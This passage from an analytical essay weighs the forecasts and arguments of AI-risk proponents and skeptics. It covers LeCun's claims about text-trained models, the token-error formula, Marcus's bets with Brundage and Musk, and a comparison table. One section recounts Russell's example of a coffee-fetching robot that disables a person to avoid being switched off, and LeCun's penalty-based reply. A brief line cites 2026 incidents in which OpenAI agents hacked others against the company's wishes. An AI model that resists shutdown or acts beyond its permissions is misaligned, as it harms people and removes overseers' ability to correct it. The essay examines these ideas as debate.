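LeCun has long argued that systems trained on text can't understand the physical world. In a January 2022 podcast, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, but he believed no text explains this, so even a far more powerful text model would never learn it. ChatGPT, released that November, could say what would happen to the object.

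One correct answer refutes the example he chose himself, but not his whole view, since a model might get this case right and still plan badly in a real kitchen. The evidence here doesn't include a dated statement in which he withdraws the example or explains what went wrong.

In 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument, which is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

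(1 − e)ⁿ.

If errors are never repaired, an error rate of 0.1% per token gives a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a mistake and a less than 0.01% chance for 10,000, which would make long pieces of work hopeless. But newer systems reread what they have written, run tests and fix mistakes. If they repair 99% of their errors, the effective rate falls to 0.001%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens rises to 90%. By April 2026, AI could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours, so the assumption that errors are never repaired no longer describes the systems people use. A reader can check that the formula is correct and that only this assumption failed.

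LeCun gave his reasons for dismissing catastrophe most clearly in a 2019 Facebook exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which Bengio also took part. Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets 1 point for fetching the coffee, and there is a chance q that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it can disable the person first. So it disables the person, however small q is, even though it has no instinct for survival.

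LeCun replied that only a fool would build such a machine without safeguards. In Russell's example, a designer could subtract c points for disabling anyone. The robot's expected score is then 1 − c if it attacks and 1 − q if it doesn't, so it won't attack whenever c is larger than q. They therefore disagree about whether designers can list everything that deserves a penalty and make a trained system follow the list. LeCun thinks that is ordinary engineering, while Russell thinks a very capable machine would find whatever the designers left out.

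LeCun answered a strong critic on the central point, and he debated Bengio in public in Toronto in June 2023. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 are some evidence against his confidence, since the company plainly had not wanted its agents to hack anyone. He could fairly reply that those agents are language models, and that he proposes a different design with explicit goals and guardrails, which his company AMI Labs is betting on.

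He has also made a forecast that could prove wrong. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. If he is right, that will show good judgement about technology, but it won't show that AI is safe, because whatever replaces language models might be more capable and harder to control.

### Marcus's bets and the "pure fantasy" remark

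At the end of December 2024 Marcus agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, and follow a new novel, well enough to discuss either;
- write accurate short biographies, and legal briefs that cite no invented cases;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
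- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check;
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. The bet has a date, a threshold and a panel of judges, so it is easier to check than most skeptics' predictions.

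The odds are much stronger evidence of what Brundage believes than of what Marcus believes. Brundage risks ten times what Marcus does, so on the money alone he should accept only if he thinks the chance of eight successes is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks the chance is anywhere below that, whether he considers success almost impossible or likely.

The threshold also favours Marcus, because even if AI does all seven ordinary tasks, it must also do one of the three at prize level. That may have looked safe for him in 2024, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 make a discovery of that standard much easier to imagine. The judges would still have to agree that it deserves a Nobel Prize, and there isn't one for mathematics.

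Marcus has also offered Elon Musk two bets. In 2022 he offered $100,000 that AI would not reach general intelligence by 2029, and in April 2024 he offered $1 million after Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk accepted neither. The AI Forecast Ledger has since marked Musk's prediction as wrong, so Marcus would probably have won the second bet. An unaccepted offer is weaker evidence than a bet because it cost Marcus nothing in the end, but he made it to the person whose forecast he disputed, and Musk could easily have afforded to accept.

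By contrast, his remark about mathematics now looks wrong. According to Todd, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in AI mathematics "pure fantasy". AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Marcus was not alone in expecting slower progress, since the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected such a result decades later. His error was being too sure. Had he called the forecast "very unlikely", he could now say that an improbable event had happened, but by calling it a fantasy he ruled it out. The evidence used here doesn't show what he has said about the forecast since.

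Marcus has answered the other side's best-known case on extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he reviewed for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025. In September 2026 he called it the best attempt he had seen to explain how AI might destroy humanity. He praised it as a call to take risks seriously but found its account of extinction weak. His position is more careful than his headline. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but denies that they are trying to take over now or will be soon.

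In the same article, Marcus is less careful about his opponents' influence. He claims that whenever "Doomers" raise the alarm, investors give AI companies billions more. But investors have other reasons to fund companies whose revenue is growing fast, and he offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from those other reasons.

### What the comparison shows

The table lists the items the rule selected. The earlier warning about recollection applies to the entries for Bengio, LeCun and Marcus's bet.

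| Question | Yudkowsky | Bengio | LeCun | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a leading critic | 2025: website for the book; colleagues reply for him | July 2024: long essay, few critics named | 2019: exchange with Russell | 2025 and 2026: answers to the book |
| Largest error | 2021: concedes his 1999 forecasts, as a joke | 2023: says he was slow to see the danger | | |
| Change of mind explained | Before 2003 he wanted to build such AI quickly; later essays explain why he stopped | 2023: ChatGPT, and a shorter timeline | | |
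| Most specific forecast | 2021: at least 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025, which AI won | 2023: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years | January 2025: language models no longer central by 2030 | December 2024: ten-task bet, due at the end of 2027 |
| Scrutiny of the main claim | Open comments on forums; reviews of a trade book | Expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, though not for his own estimate | Public replies from Russell | Public replies to his newsletter |

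The four blanks in the skeptics' columns are a poor reason to prefer the proponents, whose columns have none. The blanks mark missing evidence, which a thorough search might find. Yudkowsky's largest errors are more than twenty years old, so he has had much longer to admit them than Marcus has had since September. The question about changes of mind also favours people who changed theirs. LeCun has held much the same view of the danger since at least 2019, which is no fault if his reasons still hold.

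Yudkowsky avoids putting dates on his predictions, Bengio's forecast can't be proved wrong for many years, and LeCun and Marcus have each confidently called something impossible shortly before it happened. Marcus has made the most precise forecast of the four, and Bengio has given the best explanation for changing his view. None of them has a peer-reviewed estimate of the risk. Without the column headings, a reader would struggle to tell which of the four warn of catastrophe and which dismiss it.

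The table would have looked different with other people in it. Replacing LeCun with Steven Pinker would have added two long written replies to a named critic on the skeptics' side, the second being Pinker's essay of November 2026, but removed a dated forecast. Arvind Narayanan would have added a joint statement with opponents and a published condition under which his view fails. Among those who warn of catastrophe, Roman Yampolskiy would have added a figure of 99.99% and little else that the earlier sections found, while Daniel Kokotajlo would have added a long record of dated revisions. Alexander would have added exact quotations from his opponent and a harsh tone.

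There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to choose two people from Yudkowsky, Bengio, Yampolskiy and Kokotajlo and two from LeCun, Marcus, Pinker and Narayanan. A partisan of either side could find a comparison among them that suits their case. The four people here were chosen for their fame, and the evidence on pundits suggests that famous experts are less accurate than obscure ones, so even a complete table would describe the people the public hears from rather than expert opinion as a whole.
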